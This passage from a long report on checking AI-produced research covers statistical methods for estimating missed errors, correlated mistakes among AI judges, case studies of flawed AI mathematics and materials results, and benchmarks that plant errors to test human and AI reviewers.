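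Accepting confident machine labels and reading only from the remainder also proved risky. In one version, only 0.2% of the accepted dollars were mislabeled. Yet with a budget of 100 labels, intervals meant to contain the true total 95% of the time did so only 47% of the time, because they were calculated as if the accepted labels were perfect. Checking a small random sample of the accepted labels would let people estimate that error.

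### Letting the first errors guide the search

People who do not know where errors cluster can use the first errors they find to decide what to read next. In *adaptive cluster sampling*, which Steven Thompson introduced in 1990, they start with a random sample. Whenever a sampled result is wrong, they read its neighbours, then the neighbours of any of those that are wrong, and continue until they find only correct results. The method suits things that are rare and clustered. *A mixture model for rare and clustered populations under adaptive cluster sampling* (2014) gives endangered species, drug users and people with rare diseases as examples, and ecologists have used such designs to count waterfowl and rare plants.

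The adaptive method helps people follow up an error but does little to help them find the first one. If people begin by reading 300 of the million results, chosen uniformly at random, they have a 26% chance of finding an error, and 30 more reads in the same field would then turn up about three others. In the other 74% of cases they find no errors, so the adaptive stage never begins.

Someone also has to decide whether neighbours are results in the same field, results that answer similar prompts, or results that cite the same lemma. *Model-based Inference for Rare and Clustered Populations from Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (2020) notes that the method needs some prior knowledge of the population's structure, perhaps from a preliminary survey. According to *Adaptive two-stage sequential double sampling* (2018), another drawback is that nobody controls the final sample size. If all results in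 a field count as neighbours, one error would commit readers to all 10,000, or more than 130 years of work at three days each. Salehi and Smith proposed a version in 2005 that keeps the sample within reasonable bounds. As with any targeted reading, the raw share of errors among the results read would overstate the error rate.

Software can sometimes propose how to divide the cases. A *slice discovery* program, such as *Domino* (2022), takes an AI model and a set of cases with known correct answers, and returns groups of similar cases on which the model does unusually badly. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that people do not have to anticipate these groups. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) requires the errors in a group to share the same causes, which is close to the definition of an error class. Its method groups cases by which training examples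 influenced the model's predictions, but users must still work out what in those examples caused the mistake.

These programs need many known errors before they can find a pattern. Developers cannot simply take them from the model's training data. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that a model usually fits that data almost perfectly and that its mistakes there reveal little. In the example, 300 random reads produce 0.3 errors on average, which is too few to group. Slice discovery is therefore most useful where checking takes little effort or where people already have a large set of known answers.

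A group that the software finds can also mislead. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) reports that models that do badly on a discovered group often do not do badly on the full set of cases that fit its description. If a program finds eight faulty proofs and someone labels them "proofs about infinite graphs", the label suggests a hypothesis, that proofs about infinite graphs tend to be faulty. Reading thirty proofs chosen at random from all those about infinite graphs would test it fairly. Once people are confident that they have identified an error class, a machine can search all the results for it.

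### Estimating what nobody has found

Two readers who check the same results can estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first reader caught 10 of the second's 15 errors, or two thirds. If the first reader caught the same share of all errors, then 20 is two thirds of the total, which is about 30. Together the readers have found 25 different errors, so about five remain.

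Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, set out this method for two people checking a book. If they find *A* and *B* errors, with *C* in common, then

$$\text{total} \approx \frac{AB}{C}, \qquad \text{missed by both} \approx \frac{(A-C)(B-C)}{C}$$

Ecologists use the same calculation, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

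False alarms make the estimate too high. If three of the second reader's 15 errors are not real, and the first reader did not mark them, the estimate should be 20 × 12 / 10 = 24, not 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect on the Riemann proof, using the links between its parts instead of errors. The compiled proof records every link, so they could compare the estimate with the true number. They treated this record as one reader and a simple text search as the other. Of the links between files that the search reported, 18% were false, and the capture-recapture estimate was 22% too high. The search also missed 84% of the real links, but this did not affect the estimate because the compiled record had missed none.

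*Good-Turing estimation* uses the causes seen only once to estimate what share of errors have causes that readers have not yet seen. Suppose readers find 60 errors in a random sample and sort them by cause, and six of the causes occur only once. The method estimates the unseen share at 6/60, or 10%. The reason is that if each error is set aside in turn, only those six have a cause that does not appear among the other 59, so 6 of the 60 would have had a cause new to readers who had seen the rest.

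The estimate is rough when readers have found few errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee: with probability at least 1 − *γ*, the estimate from *N* observations is within

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

of the true share. For 95% confidence and a margin of ten percentage points, readers would need about 2,600 errors. With 60 errors the guaranteed margin is about 67 points, which is almost no guarantee, although the estimate is usually much closer than this worst case.

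Anne Chao published a companion formula in 1984 that estimates a minimum for the number of unseen classes. The formula divides the square of the number of classes seen once by twice the number seen twice. With six classes seen once and four seen twice, there are probably at least four or five unseen classes. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts this kind of reasoning to AI systems in use, and also counts situations that have come up too rarely for anyone to rely on the system in them.

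Both formulas assume that readers can tell whether two errors belong to the same class, which is often a matter of degree. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) extends the method from identical items to similar ones. Readers could use it to estimate how likely the next error is to resemble one they have met exactly once. They would again set aside each error in turn, but check whether it is close to a one-off among the rest. Yi proves that even when the classes overlap, the method's worst-case accuracy matches that of the classical method up to a constant factor. Readers have to decide what counts as "close" before they look at the data.

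### Errors that every reader misses

Capture-recapture assumes that one reader's chance of noticing an error does not depend on whether the other noticed it. Polya calls this independence "an essential assumption", but the assumption easily fails, even if the readers never speak to each other. Suppose a set of results contains 100 errors, and each reader catches 90% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each reader finds 50 errors, and 41 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The readers have found 59 between them, so they will conclude that about two remain, when 41 do.

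The two readers found mostly easy errors, and the large overlap between their findings makes both look more thorough than they are. An estimate of the total number of errors based on overlap is therefore best treated as a minimum, provided someone has first removed the false alarms.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two readers who err together. Applied to readers who miss shares *u* and *v* of the errors, with correlation *ρ* between their misses, it becomes

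$$\text{share missed by both} = uv + \rho\sqrt{u(1-u)\,v(1-v)}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 errors, and the first reader misses 10% of them and the second misses 5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about five of the same errors. If their misses overlap as much as possible, both miss the same 50. The first reader then finds 900 errors, the second finds those 900 and 50 more, and the formula estimates a total of 900 × 950 / 900 = 950. Because the readers have found 950 errors between them, they will conclude that they have found them all, although 50 remain.

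AI readers share many of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the design effect to a panel of nine AI judges, treating the panel as one batch. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. In Koomullil's study, all three language models differed from the agreed human label on 3.8% of the sampled descriptions, compared with 0.2% expected if their errors had been independent.

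Using a different model as the second reader helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes.

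Disagreement between AI readers is still a useful signal, as long as nobody settles it by a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so a person who looked into every disagreement would have seen nearly all the questions that the vote got wrong.

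If a checker never notices a kind of error, its results contain no data for estimating how often that error occurs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic checker that flagged nothing in one set of conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which corrects a flag rate for known misses and false alarms, then gives an error rate of zero or below. A second checker that missed the same defects would have agreed with the first, so capture-recapture would have had no overlap between their findings to use. People found the 23 defects only by reading the conversations themselves.

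## What people found when they read machine output closely

Several groups have read enough machine output to describe the mistakes in it. Their counts are hard to compare because each group chose its results differently and some had AI models do part of the reading. One of the fullest comes from a Google DeepMind team that ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on 700 unsolved problems in December 2025.

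### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) took 700 problems from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects questions posed by Paul Erdős. The site listed them all as open, which in practice means that someone had searched for a published solution and failed to find one. They explain that their team could not have graded an answer to every problem, so they used Aletheia's verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary language, to select the answers people would see, and it passed 212.

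People then read the answers in two rounds. Most first-round readers were not specialists in the relevant fields, and they worked quickly, at the risk of noisier judgements, until 27 candidates remained. Specialists studied those 27 carefully and consulted outside experts when they could not tell whether a correct solution was new. Twelve of the 212 answers could not be graded, for instance because the question was too open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

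The other 50 technically correct answers are all valid proofs of something other than the intended statement, often something trivial. The usual cause was an ambiguous term. Bloom's site lists its conventions for such terms, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. For example, it mixed up additive and Dirichlet convolution, two ways of combining a pair of number sequences. To get the sixth term of the result, additive convolution multiplies entries whose positions add up to 6, such as the second and the fourth, while Dirichlet convolution multiplies entries whose positions multiply to 6, such as the second and the third. A problem can be hard for one kind of convolution and easy for the other.

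In other cases the website, or Erdős himself, had left out or miscopied a condition. Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution to problem 75 as the site states it. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had intended a different problem. The site had accurately copied his flawed wording.

The readers' finding also applies to problems Aletheia has yet to attempt, because a missing list of conventions will affect every problem that uses those terms. Supplying the list should prevent many of the mistakes. It is harder to generalize from the 137 flawed proofs, because the count alone does not show whether they share a cause.

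The team at one point counted nine new solutions that Aletheia had found unaided, but after more searching and advice from outside experts, they counted five. The other eight of the 13 meaningful answers already had solutions in the literature. The team spent longer establishing this and working out what each problem was supposed to mean than checking the mathematics. Feng and colleagues add that formal verification would not have helped with either task. They also found small errors in otherwise sound arguments. In one answer, Aletheia cited a theorem that nobody on the team could find. It resembled a real theorem but had the wrong exponents, and the argument still worked once the team corrected them.

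These figures describe only the answers that the verifier accepted. Feng and colleagues mention no sample from the other 488 in describing their procedure, so the number of correct solutions the verifier rejected is unknown. If the team had read 60 of the 488 at random and found every rejection justified, it could have said with 95% confidence that at most 22 correct solutions were lost. The count of flawed answers is also less certain than it looks, because specialists vetted only 27 candidates and at least 173 of the 200 grades therefore rest on the quick round.

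First Proof, a smaller test from early 2026, avoided the problem of unread answers because it had only ten research problems, few enough for experts to read every answer. The experts who created the challenge had already solved all ten. OpenAI ran an internal model on the problems and published its attempts. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company acknowledged that correctness in such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". Eight months later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once.

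### One sign error, three papers

The manuscripts in the October 2026 release concern 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given its model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* does not explain how the company chose which results to include, so mathematicians can learn little from the published results about the model's attempts at the other 3,600 or so problems.

After publication, readers chose which results to study. OpenAI gave them summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results and promised to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI, which will steer more reading towards the results that seem most important. TechSpot reported that the release included advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium Prize Problems, which were certain to attract readers. Most of the 722 manuscripts lack that appeal. In its introduction to the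 collection, OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof may contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on a construction that the error had broken. One of the three dealt with a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is a Millennium Prize Problem. None had a Lean version.

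OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and one outdated citation. By 9 October the company had changed or withdrawn 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. That figure is not an error rate, because some of the changes were minor and nobody recorded how many manuscripts had been read closely. Seventeen corrections would be reassuring if readers had studied 700 manuscripts but alarming if they had studied 50.

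The three withdrawals show that reading one paper closely can expose faults in others that the reader never opened. Once someone knew that the construction had failed, the links between the papers showed which others relied on it. But this method works only for errors that spread through a shared result. If the model tends to drop minus signs in a certain kind of calculation, the mistake could appear in twenty unrelated manuscripts, and someone would have to recognise the pattern and search for it.

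The number of future readers is also uncertain. The day after the release, a group of professional mathematicians called on colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, and Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, reposted the appeal. If many mathematicians follow it, fewer corrections will appear, which may make the collection look more reliable.

### Why a checked proof still needs a reader

Lean would have caught this kind of sign error in any proof it checked. But a Lean file supports a paper only if it proves what the paper claims, and many of the files in the release do not. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at the 290 results that came with Lean code. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he reports that for about 38 of them (13%), the code does not even state the paper's main theorem.

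One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960. The accompanying code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in its own right. He does not accuse OpenAI of deception. The company said only that the code went with the papers, and his impression is that it published before some of the formal versions were complete. But anyone who assumes that papers with Lean code are safe, and sends human readers elsewhere, will skip 38 papers whose main result no computer has checked.

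Even when the code does state the theorem, someone has to read the statement. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3: \quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed and would reject only an attempted proof of it.

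Anyone who tried to prove the statement would quickly discover this mistake. But if the author had instead accidentally added the condition that *a* and *b* are equal and positive, the statement would be true and fairly easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof even though the theorem was far weaker than intended. A successful proof is therefore good evidence against errors that make a statement false, but poor evidence against errors that make it too easy, like those in the 50 meaningless Aletheia answers.

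Reading a statement can take much longer than this example suggests, because the reader must also check every definition it uses. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code outside Lean's main, expert-reviewed mathematical library. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.

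Running the proof checker takes effort too. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code exhausted his computer's memory. He declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a 96-core machine that could compile it. He also says that for many papers in the OpenAI release, nobody has yet systematically done the checks he recommends, although he has no reason to expect them to fail.

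People who write formal statements with care still get many wrong. According to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection contained 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026, and its maintainers had by then accepted 511 fixes for statements that did not have the intended meaning. That is about one fix for every seven statements. The share of faulty statements could be lower, because some may have needed several fixes, or higher, because faulty statements that nobody has examined have not been fixed.

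Browning and colleagues offer a better measurement from their own work. Over ten months they wrote Lean statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading mathematics journal. They then reviewed each statement in depth for wrong edge cases, missing assumptions and misreadings of the paper. They asked AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to audit the same statements only after this review, and people reviewed everything the models reported.

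The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements that experts had already reviewed. For seven others, they found that the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. They found no mathematically significant problems with the remaining 32. Human review therefore doesn't guarantee that a statement is correct, and a second check by a machine can be useful.

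The team had begun with the statements that were easiest to express in Lean. Of the 50, 36 came from the lowest of five difficulty levels and none from the top two, so the rate of 11 in 50 may not hold for harder papers. Nobody has reported another mistake in the corrected statements since the release, and outsiders had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of them by 2 October, which rules out most errors that would make a statement false.

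### New materials that were already known

Materials science had a similar dispute two years earlier. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which it listed as the most stable. At the same time, researchers in Berkeley reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made more than 40 new compounds in 17 days with little human help. Both papers appeared in *Nature*, and chemists then began to examine the individual materials.

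In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, specialists in solid-state chemistry, examined a small part of GNoME's enormous list of predictions. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful, but they did not claim that the list contained nothing of value.

The A-Lab's list of 43 products was short enough for Leeman and colleagues (2024) to check in full. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, they concluded that none was a new material. The most common fault came from the predictions, which assigned every element its own fixed positions in the crystal, although in real crystals different elements often share positions at random. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials of this kind, which the laboratory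 had mistaken for new, ordered ones. They also judged that the automatic analysis of X-ray patterns, which the A-Lab used to identify its products, was not yet reliable.

As with Aletheia's missing conventions, people found a fault by studying a few dozen results in depth, and it affected many more. Cheetham and Seshadri had also objected that many of GNoME's predictions order metal atoms in ways that are unlikely in nature. In 2025, Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the same fault affected a compound presented as a success of MatterGen, a Microsoft system that designs materials. He said the compound was a disordered material that chemists had described in 1972. Once chemists have described the fault, a machine can search a whole list for it. But Cheetham and Seshadri could not say how many of GNoME's 380,000 predictions have it, because they had not drawn a random sample.

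### Numbers and claims in AI-written reports

People have also graded individual sentences and numbers in research written up by AI systems. Kosmos, which Edison Scientific introduced in 2025, analyses data and searches the literature for hours before writing a report. For the paper that introduced it, scientists graded 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. They judged 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis accurate and 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted or combined findings.

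That gap suggests where a reader with little time should look, but three reports are weak evidence for a general rate, especially since the statements within each report are related.

Two audits from November 2026 cover finished papers, both done by Nguyen and Bagci of Northwestern University to test software they had built. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), they asked how often AI writers get numbers wrong. They had Claude models revise papers based on ten real research projects, some through four rounds of criticism from an AI reviewer. The models added or changed 1,192 numbers in the 40 finished drafts, and the researchers randomly sampled 300 of them, spread over the ten projects.

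Two AI models then recalculated the 300 numbers from the raw data without seeing each other's verdicts. They agreed that 13 were wrong, or about 4%. Many of the 300 were not claims about the data, and those 13 made up 6% of the 206 that both models judged either right or wrong. Most of the errors were small and plausible. One writer had rounded −3.05% to −3.0%, and another had reported a gain of 48 percentage points when the data showed 48 more successes in 200 attempts, or 24 points.

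One member of the team recalculated 122 of the numbers by hand without seeing the models' results. These included every number that both models had marked wrong, every number they had marked differently, and every number they had both marked correct but that PaperAnchor, the checking software, had flagged. The other 76 were a random sample of the numbers that had passed every check.

The human reader found 16 errors and the models found 13, but only ten errors appear on both lists. The reader cleared three numbers that both models had marked as wrong, confirmed four of the nine disputed errors, and found two that both models had missed. Using the models' verdicts instead of the reader's would hardly change an estimate of the error rate, but someone who used them to correct the papers would miss six errors and change three numbers that were right. A colleague who independently recalculated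 50 of the numbers disagreed with the reader about three.

The reader recalculated 76 numbers that had passed every check and found none wrong. Nobody recalculated another 93 numbers that had passed in the same way, but the researchers can say with 95% confidence that at most four of those are wrong, assuming the reader missed nothing in the 76. They can make this estimate because they hand-checked some numbers that nobody suspected, a step the Aletheia team does not report taking.

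PaperAnchor requires the AI writer to supply a few lines of code, called a recipe, that recalculate each number from the data. It flagged 14 of the 16 errors, along with 27 numbers that the human reader found correct. It missed the other two errors because the recipe correctly calculated a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence, a problem similar to the one in Aletheia's proofs. In one case the writer had counted 14 data series, but the count in that sentence should have been 12 because two of the series were variants of others.

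An auditor who starts from the writer's explanation can inherit the writer's mistake. In an earlier audit, the auditor could see the writers' recipes. When Nguyen and Bagci repeated the audit without the recipes, the new verdicts contradicted 17 of the 40 errors that the earlier audit had reported. In about ten of those 17 cases, the earlier auditor had followed a recipe that calculated the wrong quantity. It is therefore safer for an auditor to start with only the data and the sentence being checked.

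In the other audit, from *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), two people read five finished papers without knowing which system had written each one. Two came from the ScientistCrew system, in which 30 specialised AI agents write a paper together and software checks the work each time one agent passes it to another. A single AI agent wrote the other three. The readers used an AI assistant to refine their checklists but made every judgement themselves.

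Of the 618 numbers they checked, one was wrong, a *p*-value that they could not reproduce from the data. The error rate was far higher in the random sample of 300, but that sample contained only numbers that AI writers had added or changed while revising papers on real projects. The five papers came from three tasks. Two of the tasks were small studies, and the researchers had picked one of those because people could check every claim in it by hand. Results that are easy to check may also be easy to get right, which could partly explain the lower error rate.

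The readers found more problems with the claims, where five of about 180 sentences went further than the evidence. One paper stated in its abstract that mislabelled data lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only logistic regression. Another presented an average result as a general rule, although its own table contained an exception. The papers by ScientistCrew were no better in this respect than those by the single agent, despite the extra checking.

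The readers' findings led the researchers to the cause. ScientistCrew keeps a list of claims that the data support, and its AI auditor compares each sentence with that list. The auditor matched the sentence about linear classifiers to the supported claim about logistic regression, then accepted the broader wording. It objected to the sentence when it read the finished paper without the list.

Nguyen and Bagci then made the system also list what each study had not tested. With this change, the auditor flagged four of the five overbroad sentences, up from three, and 21 of the 173 sentences that people had accepted, down from 24. But the researchers wrote the new rules after seeing which sentences the readers had marked, so only papers that weren't used to design the rules can show whether the auditor now catches overbroad claims in general.

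## Tests with planted errors on human readers and language models

Nguyen and Bagci could test their AI auditor only against the five overbroad sentences that two people had noticed. If those people overlooked a sixth, missing it would not have lowered the auditor's score. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inserting errors into a paper themselves, giving it to readers who don't know where the errors are, and counting how many the readers report. To measure false alarms, they also hand out copies with no inserted errors.

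Suppose a reader gets 20 papers with one planted error each and 20 clean copies. The reader finds 12 of the errors and wrongly marks one clean copy, for a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The 95% Wilson intervals are 39% to 78% for the detection rate and 1% to 24% for the false alarm rate. When most results are sound, the uncertainty about false alarms matters more, because the number of sound results that people study needlessly could vary by a factor of more than 20. A good test therefore needs many clean copies, and most of the experiments on papers described below have none.

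### What journal reviewers catch

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports commented on an average of two weaknesses. None spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. The experiment tested whether hiding the authors' names or requiring reviewers to sign their reports improved the reviews, and neither made a difference.

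In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues reported a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Some reviewers were trained, either face to face or with a self-taught package, but the training helped only slightly. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and also concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

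These counts could understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may not bother to list the others. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they reported even fewer errors. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, and fewer than 40% of the rest did.

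Deep study should catch more errors than ordinary reviewing, because the reader keeps going until they can judge whether the result holds. These trials don't show how many more it would catch.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Both trials put many errors into each paper. Errors may be much rarer in a large set of machine results, and people miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts.

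Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that mammography specialists missed 30% of cancers when the cases appeared among their normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common. The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

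Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that when targets are rare, searchers can still tell them from other items about as well, but mainly become more reluctant to report one. Feedback appears to matter, because a long run of confirmed "nothing here" answers teaches people to expect nothing. In several experiments, the effect disappeared when researchers withheld feedback. People who read AI-written proofs seldom learn what they missed, so they may be less prone to this effect than a baggage screener who gets a verdict on every bag.

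All of these tasks are visual searches that last seconds or minutes. Some of the misses come from a habit of pressing the "absent" button too quickly, which can hardly explain why a reader would miss an error after three days of study. The size of the effect in deep study is therefore unknown. Still, the effect is a reason to distrust detection rates from tests in which half the papers contain an error. The mammography specialists would have scored 88% on such a test and 70% in their daily work.

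One remedy is to keep planting errors after the test is over. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the experimenters mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. Many countries require something similar at airports, where software projects fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Supervisors use the results to monitor each screener, so these images can also measure detection rates continuously.

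However, when Becker and colleagues asked students to look for two different letters, the students improved mainly on the letter that appeared more often in the extra trials. A laboratory that plants only sign errors might therefore make its readers better at finding sign errors but not misread definitions. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that, in simulated screening, inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

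Help from a machine may also change how people search. Caruso and colleagues list AI cues among the factors that shape the rare-target effect. The tests of language models below mostly score the model alone, so they don't measure what a person would catch when using the model's list.

### Language models take the test

In an early trial by Liu and Shah, language models found the planted error in 7 of 13 short computer science papers, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). Full-length papers proved much harder. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, by Son, Hong and colleagues, introduced the SPOT test in May 2025. It uses 91 errors acknowledged by the papers' own authors, drawn from 83 recent papers, rather than planted ones. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them on average, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list.

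o3's detection rate varied widely by type of error. In four attempts at each paper, it found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, which made up 27 of the 91 errors. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated images. Someone who chose o3 to screen biology papers because it did well on mathematics would have missed this entire type of error.

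*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, late 2025) used AI models to insert errors into machine-learning papers, with each error undermining a central claim. The test has 713 paper-error pairs. The best model, GPT 5, found 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages per paper, and 19.2% when it could name only three. A person following up its suggestions would have to check up to seven more passages per paper to find about twice as many errors.

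Error-detection scores rose in 2026. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics, for *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when it reviewed a whole paper from a single prompt, and 71.6% inside OpenAIReview, a program that has the model read one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports less success in mathematics. It used 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a flawed result, and about 40% of the known errors remained uncaught after eight attempts.

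Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 did best and caught 71, while the weakest system, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something the paper needed to say. For example, Litvak removed one paper's preregistration details and its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Without that statement, a reader should wonder whether the researchers had tried many measures and reported only those that worked.

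Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, 71 of which caught planted errors. Some of the other 441 may also have been right, because the original papers had flaws of their own.

### A test with clean copies

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, included clean copies of papers to check for false alarms. They compared their test with eleven earlier reviewing systems and benchmarks and found only one that fully checked for false alarms in this way. They made three altered copies and one clean copy of each of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Most altered copies contained four errors, one each in the mathematics, the numbers, the citations and the general argument. The errors came in three grades of severity. For example, a subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, while a blatant one might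 be an equation whose units could not match.

Researchers tested twelve reviewing systems on 357 planted errors. In astrophysics, Skepthical, which the researchers had built themselves, caught the most, at 70.6%. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 81.1% and Skepthical 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most systems caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, but the three strongest caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle ones.

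Catching citation errors depends partly on whether the reviewer reads the cited papers. Skepthical, which always fetches and reads them, caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code, an AI agent, could have downloaded the same papers but never did.

Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of a system's flags that are clearly false, whereas a filter's false alarm rate is the share of sound results that it flags. On the 15 clean astrophysics papers, Skepthical raised 106 flags, of which about three, or 2.8%, were clearly false. That rate is impressive for someone who wants accurate comments, but Skepthical raised about seven flags per paper, so a filter that sent every flagged paper to a human reader might send nearly all of them. A usable filter needs a threshold, such as counting only errors that would overturn the main result,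 and researchers then have to measure false alarms at that threshold.

Mathematical flags were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Mathematical flags are also among those that take the most expertise to check. AI models and software made most of these judgements, and a person checked only the detection results for one paper.

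### Real errors in mathematics papers

The highest score for finding authors' real errors comes from MathErrataBench, which the K2 Team built to test models on research mathematics (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). It has 717 issues in 200 preprints, and the team found most of them from the authors' corrections in later versions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues, including 45 of the 47 serious ones.

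Despite its high average, GPT-6 Astra found every listed issue in only 92 of the 200 papers. It found every issue and described each one correctly, including how serious it was, in only 12% of the papers. A person who relied on its report could expect to learn of nearly all the serious problems, but would often have to work out which ones were serious.

### Why the scores are not directly comparable

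The scores in these results range from 21% to 77% over eighteen months. Models have improved in that time, but the scores are not directly comparable because the tests differ in ways that can move a score by tens of points.

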